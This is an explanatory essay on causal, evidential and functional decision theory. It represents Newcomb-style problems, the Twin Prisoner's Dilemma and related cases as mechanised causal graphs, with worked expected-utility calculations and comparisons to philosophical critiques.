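# Causal, evidential and functional decision theory as operations on mechanised causal graphs

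## Newcomb's problem and how causal graphs represent it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. In most accounts, the agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights the utilities by the outcomes' probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. These accounts differ on which probabilities to use. The difference rarely matters in everyday choices, but it does in a family of thought experiments where an agent's choice is evidence about something the choice does not cause. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

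An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the best causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent proposal, the agent acts as it would like every instance of its decision procedure to act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses all three as operations on one kind of diagram, with one node for the agent's action and another for the rule that produces it.

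### The three problems

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. An agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. One-boxers therefore nearly always leave with a million dollars. But the contents of the boxes are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both yields 1,000 dollars more than taking only the opaque box would.

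Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires the predictor's 99% accuracy to hold separately among one-boxers and among two-boxers. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always writes "two boxes" is right 99% of the time without any skill. Neal notes that Isaac Levi read the figure as overall accuracy in 1975 and concluded that the problem has no determinate answer. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version that meets Neal's requirement. In it, a psychologist has run the experiment on a hundred one-boxers and a hundred two-boxers and has misjudged only one person. Neal also requires the predictor to fill the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, since earlier deliberation might influence the prediction.

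Transparent Newcomb is the same choice with two transparent boxes, so the agent sees whether the million is there before acting. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Without the condition "on seeing it full", the problem is not well defined.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect, and there is no predictor. Each player's outcomes, ranked from best to worst, are defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. The opponent has the same source code as the agent. The agent knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but can find out what the policy does only by deciding. Whether the twin's policy counts as an effect of the agent's own depends on what kind of causation the arrows in a graph represent,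 so this problem has two graphs, while the others have one each.

### Conditioning and intervening

A Bayesian network consists of a set of random variables with a joint probability distribution, and a directed acyclic graph that has the variables as its nodes. "Acyclic" means that no route along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. The variables with arrows into V are the parents of V. The graph fits the distribution if the joint probability breaks up into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents alone:

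Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

This definition does not mention causes. An example from Richard Jeffrey (1969), which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, shows why that matters. When the air pressure in a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm breaks. The causal graph has the variables A (air pressure), B (barometer) and S (storm), with arrows A → B and A → S.

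Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 20% of days. The barometer falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The overall probability of a storm is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The barometer falls with probability 0.26, of which 0.18 comes from low-pressure days, so seeing it fall raises the probability of low pressure to about 0.69 and that of a storm to about 0.58. Updating on an observed value of B in this way is called conditioning. Someone who pushes the mercury down by hand has learned nothing about the weather, so they should leave the probability of a storm at 0.24. Setting the value of B in this way is called intervening, and is written do(B = falls).

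A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network that also gives the right answer for every such intervention, because its arrows stand for direct causal influence. To compute the effect of setting a variable Y (or a set of variables) to y, one drops the factor for Y and keeps all the others:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ | do(Y = y)) = the product of Pr(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ) over every variable except Y

The formula holds for values that agree with Y = y, and all other values get probability zero. For the barometer, it leaves Pr(a) × Pr(s | a), which sums to 0.24. In the graph, the operation cuts the arrows into Y, so the change can affect Y's descendants but not its ancestors.

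The same joint distribution also fits the graph B → A → S, and as a Bayesian network that graph is just as good. In this graph B has no incoming arrows to cut, so intervening on B gives the same 0.58 as conditioning on it. The graph is therefore absurd as a causal model, since it implies that moving the mercury can bring on a storm.

Once the pressure is known, the barometer gives no further information about the storm, because conditioning on A blocks the path between B and S. On a low-pressure day, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the barometer reads.

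The smoking lesion problem is decision theory's version of the barometer example. In it, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes conditioning and intervening in this problem in terms of populations. Conditioning compares the people who actually smoke with those who don't, while intervening compares a scenario in which everyone smokes with one in which nobody does.

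### Building the Newcomb graph

Let D be the agent's action, P the prediction and U the utility. The payoff depends on what the agent takes and on what the predictor put in the box, so the graph has the arrows D → U and P → U. The action and the prediction also match 99% of the time, and the simplest way to represent this is to add a third arrow, D → P. The result is a valid Bayesian network, but D → P is not causal, because the agent chooses too late to affect the prediction. Reversing the arrow would not make it causal either, because changing the prediction would not change the action of an agent who cannot see it. Treating D → P as causal repeats the mistake in B → A → S. Intervening on D becomes the same as conditioning on it, so the graph no longer shows the difference between CDT and EDT.

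In the causal version, Barnett states, two correlated variables must have a common cause if neither is a descendant of the other. So MacDermott and colleagues add one, the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box, with arrows to both D and P, and delete D → P. The psychologist in Barnett's version could base the prediction on a gene, a study of the agent's childhood or responses to Rorschach tests. The graph resembles the weather example, with the predisposition as the air pressure, the action as the barometer and the prediction as the storm, except that the action also affects the agent's payoff.

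The graph doesn't specify exactly what a predisposition fixes, so the last step replaces the predisposition with a defined variable. A mechanised causal Bayesian network has object-level variables and mechanism variables. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism parent, Ṽ, whose value sets the probability distribution of V given its object-level parents. The mechanism of the action is the decision rule variable D̃. Its value is a rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions, which is the same as the agent's policy when there is a single decision.

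In Newcomb's problem, the arrows are D̃ → D, D̃ → P̃, P̃ → P, D → U and P → U. The utility also has a mechanism, but it plays no part in the analysis, and MacDermott and colleagues leave it out of their drawings. The agent observes nothing relevant, so D̃ has two deterministic values, "one-box" and "two-box". P̃ could, for example, be "forecast one-boxing with probability 0.99" when D̃ is "one-box", and "forecast one-boxing with probability 0.01" when D̃ is "two-box".

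The graph now separates three things that an agent might do with it:

- Conditioning on D = one-box, as in EDT, reveals the value of D̃ and so raises the probability of the million to 0.99.
- Intervening on D, as in CDT, cuts the arrow from D̃ and leaves the probability of the million wherever it was.
- Intervening on D̃, as in FDT, changes the action and the forecast together.

The arrow D̃ → P̃ is a substantive assumption about how the predictor works. Sjölander's diagram of the same problem has a similar arrow, from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, and also has no arrow from the action to the prediction. He points out that the arrow belongs there only if the predictor detects something that the agent's way of deciding affects, such as eye movements or neural activity. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education could still be fairly accurate, but the correlation would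 then come from earlier causes, and changing the agent's way of deciding would not change what is in the box. The realistic predictors that Neal describes exploit statistical patterns, and his participants can change their minds after the examination, so the arrow is doubtful in his cases. It is much easier to defend when the agent is a computer program whose source code the predictor has read, which is the kind of agent MacDermott and colleagues mainly have in mind.

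### Where mechanism variables come from

MacDermott and colleagues took mechanism variables from earlier work. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, trace them to the statistician Philip Dawid, who called them "parameter variables" in 2002. According to Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Dawid did not investigate how one mechanism might depend on another. Their own causal games are meant to represent that dependence. In a causal game, an arrow from another mechanism into an agent's decision rule means that the agent would choose a different rule if that mechanism were different.

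Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If someone lowers this probability to 0.1 and the mouse is aware of the change, its decision rule changes from "go right" to "go left". So an arrow runs from the mechanism for the cheese's position to the mouse's decision rule. The mouse has to be aware of the change because an agent can adapt only to interventions it can see before it settles on a rule. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge build their account in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) around which interventions each agent can see by that point.

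In the Newcomb graph, the arrow between mechanisms points the other way, out of the decision rule D̃, because the predictor responds to the agent. D̃ also has a probability distribution, which it lacks in a causal game. There, Hammond and colleagues specify which decision rules are rational responses to the other mechanisms, but they assign no probabilities to those rules when there are several. An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem needs these probabilities because it conditions on its own action, which it can do only if the action already has a probability.

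This also distinguishes D̃ from the "regime indicators" common in statistics, which are drawn in much the same way. In Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), such a node indicates whether someone has set a variable from outside or let it develop naturally, and it has no probability distribution.

### When the agent can see the prediction

In Transparent Newcomb the agent looks into the box before acting, so the graph gains the arrow P → D. A deterministic decision rule now assigns one action to a full box and one to an empty box, so there are four possible rules.

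In some versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself and fills the box if and only if it expects one-boxing. The table compares that version with the one MacDermott and colleagues use, assuming that the predictor in the last column makes no mistakes.

| Decision rule | Forecasts of the action that would come true | Result if the predictor forecasts the response to a full box |
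|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever the box holds | Only "one-box" | Full box; the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars |
| Two-box whatever the box holds | Only "two-box" | Empty box; the agent gets 1,000 dollars |
| One-box if and only if the box is full | Either | Full box; the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars |
| One-box if and only if the box is empty | Neither | Empty box; the agent gets nothing |

An agent could follow the rule "one-box if and only if the box is empty", and every forecast of that agent's action would be wrong. The premise that the predictor is highly accurate then fails. It fails even as a purely statistical claim that doesn't mention causation, such as that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes. This agent one-boxes only when the box is empty, so the true figure is zero.

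In a graph, the same difficulty appears as a cycle. P depends on D because the predictor forecasts the action, and D depends on P because the agent observes the prediction. A Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle, and multiplying Pr(P | D) by Pr(D | P) does not in general give a probability distribution.

MacDermott and colleagues propose the general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and never on the decision itself. A forecast of how the agent would respond to a full box satisfies this principle because it concerns one part of the agent's rule. The graph then has the arrows D̃ → P̃ → P → D, D̃ → D and the two arrows into U, and it contains no cycles. The joint distribution always exists, however accurate the prediction is about the rule and however the agent responds to what is in the box.

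The older remedy was to restrict which agents may play. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) discusses a transparent-box case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and excludes any agent whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible. This removes the last row of the table. The third row needs a separate stipulation, because either prediction would come true and the predictor can in effect decide what the agent does. Meacham assumes a stingy predictor who leaves the box empty.

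The two remedies therefore give different problems. An agent who one-boxes only when the box is full gets a million dollars in MacDermott and colleagues' version, but 1,000 dollars in Meacham's, where the million goes to those who would one-box even when the box is empty.

Meacham's ban also has to change from case to case. In a betting example he considers, an infallible predictor tells the agent before each baseball bet whether the agent will win it. Here the ban has to exclude the rule "bet on the Red Sox on hearing 'win', and on the Yankees on hearing 'lose'", which makes both announcements false in any game the Yankees win.

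The principle about decision rules can restore consistency here as well, but the predictor would have to announce "win" exactly when the agent would win on hearing "win". An agent with the excluded rule would then hear "lose", bet on the Yankees and win, so the announcement would be a false forecast. The empty box in the table's last row is also a false forecast if the agent takes it to mean "you will two-box".

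## How the three theories calculate and what they choose

MacDermott and colleagues write the expected utility that an agent maximises under each theory as follows, where Obs stands for whatever the agent observes before acting:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

EDT and CDT assign a value to each action given the agent's observation, whereas FDT assigns a value to each decision rule, using a formula that does not include the observation.

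### Newcomb's problem

The agent in Newcomb's problem observes nothing relevant, so the Obs terms drop out. An EDT agent conditions on D. Evidence can travel against an arrow as well as along it, so the news that D = one-box passes back to D̃ and then forward through P̃ and P to U. With this path open, the two actions are worth:

E[U | D = one-box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

E[U | D = two-box] = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

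The probabilities that the agent gave to its own actions beforehand make no difference to these figures, as long as neither was zero.

Once a CDT agent's intervention on D has cut the arrow D̃ → D, the only path left from the action to the utility is D → U. The box is full with some probability p, whatever the agent does:

E[U | do(D = one-box)] = 1,000,000p

E[U | do(D = two-box)] = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

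Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. A CDT agent that understands this expects to two-box, and so expects the predictor to have foreseen it. Its p is then about 0.01, and it values two-boxing at 11,000 and one-boxing at 10,000. It agrees with the EDT agent about how little two-boxers end up with, but it doesn't think one-boxing now would make it richer.

An FDT agent intervenes on D̃. No arrows point into D̃, so the intervention removes no arrows, and its effects reach U along both D̃ → D → U and D̃ → P̃ → P → U. The values are again 990,000 and 11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) get the same two figures for FDT from a similar graph in *Functional Decision Theory*.

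The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. If it is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r to an EDT or FDT agent and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so they should one-box when r exceeds 0.5005. Neal's realistic cases need only a predictor accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and he argues that taking both boxes is the rational choice in them. But if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, he concludes that even a CDT agent should one-box, because participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the prediction.

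### Transparent Newcomb

In Transparent Newcomb the agent observes P. Conditioning on P blocks the path from D back through D̃ and P̃, because the action can tell the agent nothing more about a box it can see into. Only D → U remains. For an agent looking at a full box, the EDT and CDT formulas both give 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,001,000 for two-boxing, so both agents two-box. (MacDermott and colleagues write at one point that a CDT agent should one-box here. This is a slip, and their own table of results has it two-boxing.)

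With no Obs term in the FDT formula, the path through P stays open. The FDT agent compares the four possible rules as they would look before it sees anything. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the agent would respond to a full box, the rules are worth:

| Decision rule | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if the box is full, two-box if it is empty | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 | 990,010 |
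| One-box whatever the box holds | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 | 990,000 |
| Two-box whatever the box holds | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Two-box if the box is full, one-box if it is empty | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 | 10,010 |

The FDT agent adopts the rule worth 990,010 dollars, so it leaves the 1,000 dollars when it sees the million. EDT and CDT agents act on the rule worth 11,000 dollars. MacDermott and colleagues also give 11,000, but their footnote multiplies the 1% by 1,000,000 instead of the correct 1,001,000, which would make the total 10,990.

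In Yudkowsky and Soares's own formula, the agent chooses only its response to the observation it has made. Let q be the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box. One-boxing on a full box is worth 990,000 + 10q, and two-boxing is worth 10,010 + 990q. Setting q to 1 or 0 gives the four values in the table, so the choice is the same.

### Why one change is not enough

Here the FDT calculation differs from the CDT calculation in that the agent chooses D̃ instead of D and does not condition on what it sees. With only one of these changes, the agent still two-boxes.

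Suppose the agent chooses a rule but conditions on observing a full box, using E[U | do(D̃ = d̃), P = full]. The observation fixes what the predictor did, so any rule that one-boxes on a full box is worth 1,000,000 and any rule that two-boxes on it is worth 1,001,000, and the agent two-boxes.

Now suppose the agent ignores what it sees and chooses an action using E[U | do(D = d)]. The intervention cuts both D̃ → D and P → D. The box is full with probability p whichever action the agent takes, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more than one-boxing, as in the ordinary problem.

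MacDermott and colleagues call the two changes together "updatelessness". They prefer this name to "policy selection" because selecting a policy while conditioning on the observation does not have the desired effect.

An evidential agent may be sure that it follows either "always one-box" or "always two-box" without knowing which. If it ignores the box and conditions on D alone, its action shows which rule it follows, so it values one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000. Dropping the observation is therefore enough to make this agent one-box. It still does slightly worse than the best rule, since it also one-boxes when the box is empty.

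### The objection to ignoring what one sees

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that an FDT agent that sees the million and takes one box gives up 1,000 dollars it could have taken. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls the theory's recommendations in such cases "insane". He points out that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. Among agents looking at a full box, those who follow CDT leave with 1,000 dollars more. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how likely each kind of agent is to be shown a full box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent might care about that, but he denies that it shows which choice is rational.

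William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a higher-stakes case called Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left because it predicted that the agent would take Right. If it had predicted Left, it would have put no bomb there. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. The arithmetic resembles that of Transparent Newcomb. A rule of taking Left even on seeing a bomb saves 100 dollars almost every time and is fatal with probability 10⁻²⁴, so it has the higher expected utility unless the agent values its life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. FDT therefore violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible theory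 must satisfy, which is that an agent certain of what each action will bring takes the one with the highest utility.

The usual reply appeals to precommitment. Before the predictor acts, an EDT or CDT agent would bind itself to one-box if it saw a full box, because this raises its expected winnings from 11,000 to 990,010. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent can get the same result without a binding device by acting as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent that would take both boxes when it sees they are full finds the second box empty 99 times in 100.

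Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, grants for the sake of argument that a rational agent would bind itself to one-box if it knew in advance that it would face the problem. But he holds that a bound agent only carries out a plan when it reaches the boxes and no longer decides anything, so the value of binding doesn't show that one-boxing is a rational decision. He also doubts that a general disposition to one-box is beneficial. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, and the committed one-boxers get 1,000 dollars while the two-boxers get 1,001,000.

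Yudkowsky and Soares can partly answer this objection, because they claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. In Newcomb's Revenge, the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in a different problem. But Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original Newcomb's Problem, in which the demon also rewards a disposition.

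Both calculations are correct. The 990,010 is the value of a rule before the agent looks, and the 1,001,000 is the value of an action afterwards. The two sides disagree about whether an action is rational because it belongs to the best rule. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that decision theory should cover which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" should cover how an agent should bind its future self. The post still accepts that a fully committed agent takes Left in Bomb. This concedes much of what Schwarz says about decisions while keeping FDT's behaviour.

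### Physical and logical causation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Neither player in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma observes anything that its choice could depend on, so updatelessness makes no difference. The verdict depends on what it means to intervene on D̃. Let T be the twin's action and T̃ the twin's policy, and let the agent's payoffs be 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

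On the physical reading, the intervention changes what this agent's source code compiles to on this occasion, while the twin's copy compiles as before. The two policies match only because they have a common cause, S, which one can think of as the shared code. The graph has the arrows S → D̃ → D → U and S → T̃ → T → U. On the logical reading, the intervention changes what the code compiles to on every occasion. The twin's policy then depends on the agent's, so the graph omits S and has the arrow D̃ → T̃.

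Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, and it makes little sense to imagine one correct calculator giving a different answer while the other stays the same. They regard the agent as connected in this way to its twin or to a good predictor. The colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink are not connected in this way, because imagining one repainted gives no reason to imagine the other repainted.

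An agent that intervenes on D̃ in the physical graph cuts S → D̃ and leaves the twin alone. If the twin cooperates with probability q, the values are:

E[U | do(D̃ = cooperate)] = 2q

E[U | do(D̃ = defect)] = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

Defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating, so this agent, which follows updateless CDT (UCDT), defects, as an ordinary CDT agent does. In the logical graph, the same intervention also affects U through T̃ and T. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so an FDT agent cooperates. An EDT agent cooperates on either graph, because its action is evidence about the twin's action whether the two are connected through S or through D̃ → T̃.

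The logical graph is less well founded than the physical one. What a program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to suppose something mathematically false about every option except the one it takes. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. Schwarz worries that an FDT agent could then conclude both that two-boxing would leave the box empty and that it would leave the box full. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

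MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign wherever a familiar one leaves it out. The foreign calculator could be computing something different, or the same thing in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". His worry is weakest for the twin, whose code is identical by stipulation, and stronger for a predictor who uses a different method.

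### Six theories from two distinctions

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. A theory is evidential if the agent conditions, causal if it intervenes in a physical causal model, and functional if it intervenes in a logical-causal model. It is updateful if the agent chooses D and conditions on Obs, and updateless if the agent chooses D̃ without conditioning on Obs. Combining the axes gives six theories, including an updateless EDT (UEDT) and an updateful FDT.

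| Theory | Expected utility | Graph | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D, Obs] | Either | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D), Obs] | Physical | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(D), Obs] | Logical, with D → D̃ | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| UEDT | E[U \| D̃] | Either | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
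| UCDT | E[U \| do(D̃)] | Physical | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U \| do(D̃)] | Logical | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

UCDT and FDT have the same formula and differ only in the graph, so to identify a theory one has to know both the operation and what the arrows stand for.

UCDT one-boxes in the table because MacDermott and colleagues treat the physical and logical graphs as the same in both Newcomb problems. Whether they are the same depends on what the predictor examined. If it inspected the agent's compiled policy, D̃ → P̃ is an ordinary physical arrow. But if it compiled its own copy of the source code, the code is a common cause of D̃ and P̃, as it is for the twins. Intervening on D̃ in the physical graph would then not change the prediction, and a UCDT agent would two-box.

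CDT and updateful FDT also share a formula, but changing the arrows' meaning from causal to logical is not enough to make their choices differ. In FDT's logical graph, D̃ → D still points into the action, so do(D) cuts it and the agent two-boxes and defects like a CDT agent. MacDermott and colleagues therefore propose, as an intuitive recipe, reversing the arrow to D → D̃, on the grounds that choosing an action should logically affect the rule. In Newcomb's problem, do(D) then affects U through D → D̃ → P̃ → P → U, and the agent one-boxes.

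A drawback of the recipe is that, in Transparent Newcomb, it starts from a graph that is not a causal Bayesian network. The agent's observation adds the arrow P → D, which together with the reversed arrow makes a loop, D → D̃ → P̃ → P → D. The calculation can still go ahead because intervening on D cuts P → D and breaks the loop.

Three problems are too few to tell all six theories apart. FDT and UEDT have identical rows, as do EDT and updateful FDT. MacDermott and colleagues expect FDT and UEDT to diverge only in problems that philosophers consider questionably well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. To separate EDT from updateful FDT, they cite XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In this problem, a homeowner may have termites that would cost 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars if and only if either there are no termites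 and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is free of termites.

MacDermott and colleagues write that updateful FDT "intuitively" disagrees with EDT here, presumably because paying has no effect on termites. The formula and the reversed arrow alone do not give that result. Once do(D = pay) has changed the prediction, the letter can arrive only if there are no termites, so conditioning on the letter makes paying look as good as it does to an EDT agent. To refuse, the agent would have to update on the letter first, then intervene while holding the probability of termites fixed. The order of updating and intervening makes no difference for an ordinary CDT agent, because nothing it observes lies downstream of its action.

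## Comparison with other formal accounts

### Intervening on the action

Philosophers defined CDT in terms of interventions long before Newcomb's problem was drawn as a mechanised graph. Glymour and Meek (1994) argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the debate between causal and evidential theorists is misplaced because the two sides condition on different events: evidential theorists on the action, and causal theorists on an intervention that brings the action about. Stern (2019) explains in *Decision and Intervention* that maximising conditional expected utility then gives either theory's verdicts, depending on whether the agent sees itself as intervening.

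Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended the proposal to agents who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, Hitchcock's theory disagrees with orthodox CDT only in cases like these, where a future event has caused the agent's knowledge of it.

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz raises three problems for this way of defining CDT. One is that there may be no intervention to condition on. In a causal model, an intervention on a variable has to be independent of the variable's other causes. Suppose an agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it observes the disposition imperfectly. Then the choice has no independent cause that could count as an intervention. The agent still faces a decision, just as robots do, though few people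 think robots have free will in any stronger sense.

The available interventions may also be irrelevant. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles might occasionally make it take one box. These fluctuations are technically interventions, but the agent doesn't control them, so it has no reason to choose as if it did.

Schwarz takes the last problem from earlier work by Stern. Let O be a good outcome that the action doesn't affect, and let I be an intervention on the action. The agent is unsure of the probabilities in its causal model. Under hypothesis H1, I and O each have probability 0.9, and under H2 each has probability 0.1. They are independent under both hypotheses, and the agent gives each hypothesis a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.5. Its credence in O is therefore 0.5. But I is more likely under H1, so conditioning on I raises the credence in H1 to 0.9, and the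 credence in O becomes:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The agent is certain that I has no influence on O, and yet it would favour the action because of this correlation.

Stern's remedy is to calculate expected utility under each causal hypothesis and average the results, weighted by the agent's prior credences. Schwarz points out that this is nearly the version of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s. They averaged over "dependency hypotheses" about how outcomes depend on the agent's actions. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the box is full and another is that it is empty. Two-boxing has the higher expected utility under each, even if the agent conditions on its action in the ordinary way. Schwarz concludes that CDT doesn't need interventions.

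### How far mechanised graphs answer the objections

In a mechanised graph, do(D = d) is an operation on the model, so it need not be an event with its own probability. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to measure its results. An experimenter finds agents similar enough to the one deciding, assigns them actions at random, and records what they observe and how well they do. The experimenter has to act as an outsider so that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments.

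Imagining an experiment in which the experimenter assigns the choice answers the complaint that there may be no intervention, and the muscle fluctuations drop out of the calculation. It doesn't explain why an agent should care about the experiment. In Newcomb's problem, agents assigned to one-box would find the million no more often than agents assigned to two-box. But the agent at the boxes is choosing for itself, and agents who choose for themselves find the million much more often if they one-box.

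The problem about uncertainty disappears if the causal hypotheses are values of mechanism variables. Intervening on the action doesn't change the probability of anything upstream, so the probability of H1 stays at 0.5. The probability of O also stays at 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The general result follows from the product formula for interventions. Let K be a set of variables that are not effects of D and that block every path from D to U beginning with an arrow into D. An intervention on D doesn't change the probabilities of K. Once K is known, it also makes no difference to U whether the agent conditions on D or intervenes on it. So:

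E[U | do(D = d)] = the sum over k of Pr(K = k) × E[U | D = d, K = k]

This is the Lewis–Skyrms average, with the values of K as the dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, K can be the prediction P, and two-boxing is again worth 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing. K must exclude the decision rule D̃, because a deterministic rule gives one of the actions probability zero, and the agent could not condition on that action.

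Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves a related result for acyclic causal models. Intervening gives the same probabilities as Lewis's "imaging", which moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the agent acts as supposed.

Schwarz is therefore right that interventions are unnecessary if one already knows what belongs in K. The graph is useful because it gives a test for whether something belongs in K.

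### Hidden states and repeated decisions

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses a similar average. In its one-step model, a hidden state s influences both the agent's action a and what the agent perceives afterwards. An EDT agent weights each state by P(s | a), and a CDT agent weights it by P(s). In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the box is full, which has a prior probability of 0.5, so a CDT agent values one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent assigns them the usual values of 990,000 and 11,000.

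If the arrow from s to a is read causally, it means that filling the box makes the agent more likely to one-box, which is false. This error does not affect the CDT agent, which cuts the arrow, or the EDT agent, which needs only the correlation. But the graph has no variable that an FDT agent could intervene on. Mechanised graphs provide one by separating the contents of the box from the agent's rule.

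Everitt and colleagues also show that a CDT agent's choice depends on which uncertainty the modeller puts in the hidden state. The modeller can rewrite any of their models with a single possible hidden state, treating all remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probabilities of what the agent does and perceives. EDT agents choose as before, but a CDT agent now chooses like an EDT agent that conditions on its next action, because the action can't be evidence about which hidden state holds when only one is possible. A modeller using mechanised graphs has much the same responsibility, because they must decide where the arrows go.

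The 2023 account covers only a single decision. Everitt and colleagues study agents that act repeatedly, and they find one natural way to extend CDT to this setting and two ways to extend EDT. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its plans for later actions as evidence.

They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it does not have the parasite, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has no such evidence yet, so it goes to the doctor. The two approaches coincide for CDT because intervening on a later action reveals nothing about the hidden state, so it cannot change what the agent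 expects to perceive next.

Unlike UEDT agents, policy-evidential EDT agents condition on everything they have observed. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, both kinds of sequential EDT agent refuse to look, because they know they would two-box once they saw the contents. A UEDT agent has no such reason to refuse, since it would one-box even if it saw that the box was full.

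### Modelling the cause of the choice

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even a causal decision theorist should one-box. An ordinary decision graph has a node for the action but none for what produces it. Spohn adds a "decision node", whose values are whole combinations of beliefs and desires that end in an intention, and calls the result a reflexive decision model.

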